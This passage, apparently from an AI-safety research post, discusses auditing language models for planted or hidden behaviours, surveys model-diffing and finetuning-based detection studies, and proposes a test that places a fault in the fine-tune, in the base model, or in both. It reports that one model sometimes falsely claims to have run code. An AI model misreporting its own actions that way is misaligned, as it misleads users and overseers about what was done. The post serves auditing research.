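In an example from Google DeepMind's post, researchers changed how a model indented Python code when a prompt mentioned an animal. An auditor with access to only the changed model reported instead that it named all the dogs and cats in its stories "Barnaby". This scored zero because the answer key covered only the planted change. But that change affected only code, so if the finding was correct, the auditor had found a quirk inherited from the original model.

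Some methods don't need a clean reference model, but they still depend on a difference between two models. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two nearly identical models, only one of which had a planted behaviour, without telling them which. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes creating a reference by training another model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary text. If the fault also affects that activity, the reference learns it too and the difference disappears.

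AI models can inherit faults from earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that models used to score answers during training take on biases from the models they are built from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces some biases in language models' judgements to pretraining, although it compared only two base models and two fine-tuning datasets.

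In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test a model for a suspected behaviour without using its previous version. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of the adapter's weights change. A model that already has the tendency should need fewer adjustable weights to learn the behaviour. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, although nobody planted this behaviour. With 5 per cent of the weights adjustable, it reached 64 per cent of its score with all of them adjustable. It reached 0 per cent for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model.

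This method could find an inherited fault, but only if the auditor already suspects it. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### The same fault in different places

A fairer test would put the same fault in the change, in the old model, or partly in each. For example, the fault could be telling people to bake a cake at 350 degrees Celsius instead of 350 degrees Fahrenheit (about 177 Celsius).

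| Location of the fault | Old model | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Gives correct temperatures | Recipes that wrongly say 350°C |
| The old model | Already says 350°C | Business letters |
| Split between them | Adds "Celsius" when a recipe gives no unit, which is right for the European recipes it knows | Correct American recipes that say "350 degrees" |

When the fault is split between the old model and the new recipes, a reviewer could read every new recipe without finding a mistake, and the old model would have given sensible temperatures. The fault appears only when fine-tuning combines the old model's assumption with the new recipes, just as the shop's crash appeared only when an old function received an empty order.

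All three new models should give the wrong temperature equally often, and a fourth pair of models without the fault would measure false alarms. Auditors should look for faults in the new model, not just differences. The study should report a separate detection rate for each location. Another group of auditors, with access to only the new model, would show whether the comparison helps or distracts.

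The researchers would also have to check that the old model was clean where it was supposed to be. Failing to find a matching feature wouldn't be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a feature's apparent absence from the original model doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying representation, and crosscoders can produce the same kind of error.

No published study appears to have run this test. Szablewski and colleagues came closest. They expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be harder to find, but they compared their models with versions that didn't have the behaviour, so they didn't test one inherited from an earlier stage.

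A method that uses only the weight difference would almost certainly miss a fault in the old model, because subtraction removes whatever the two models share. But an agent that reads both models' answers might notice that both recommend 350°C, and score amplification might work with a different reference. It is harder to predict whether these methods would find the split fault. Comparing outputs could reveal it if someone asked for an American recipe. Examining the weights might show only that the new model had learned about American baking, which is true and sounds harmless.

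Researchers could run part of the test with little extra work, using models they already have. They could take an AuditBench model as the old version, fine-tune it on harmless data, and check that the planted behaviour remained. Running the existing diffing methods on that pair would show which of them can find a fault that both versions share.
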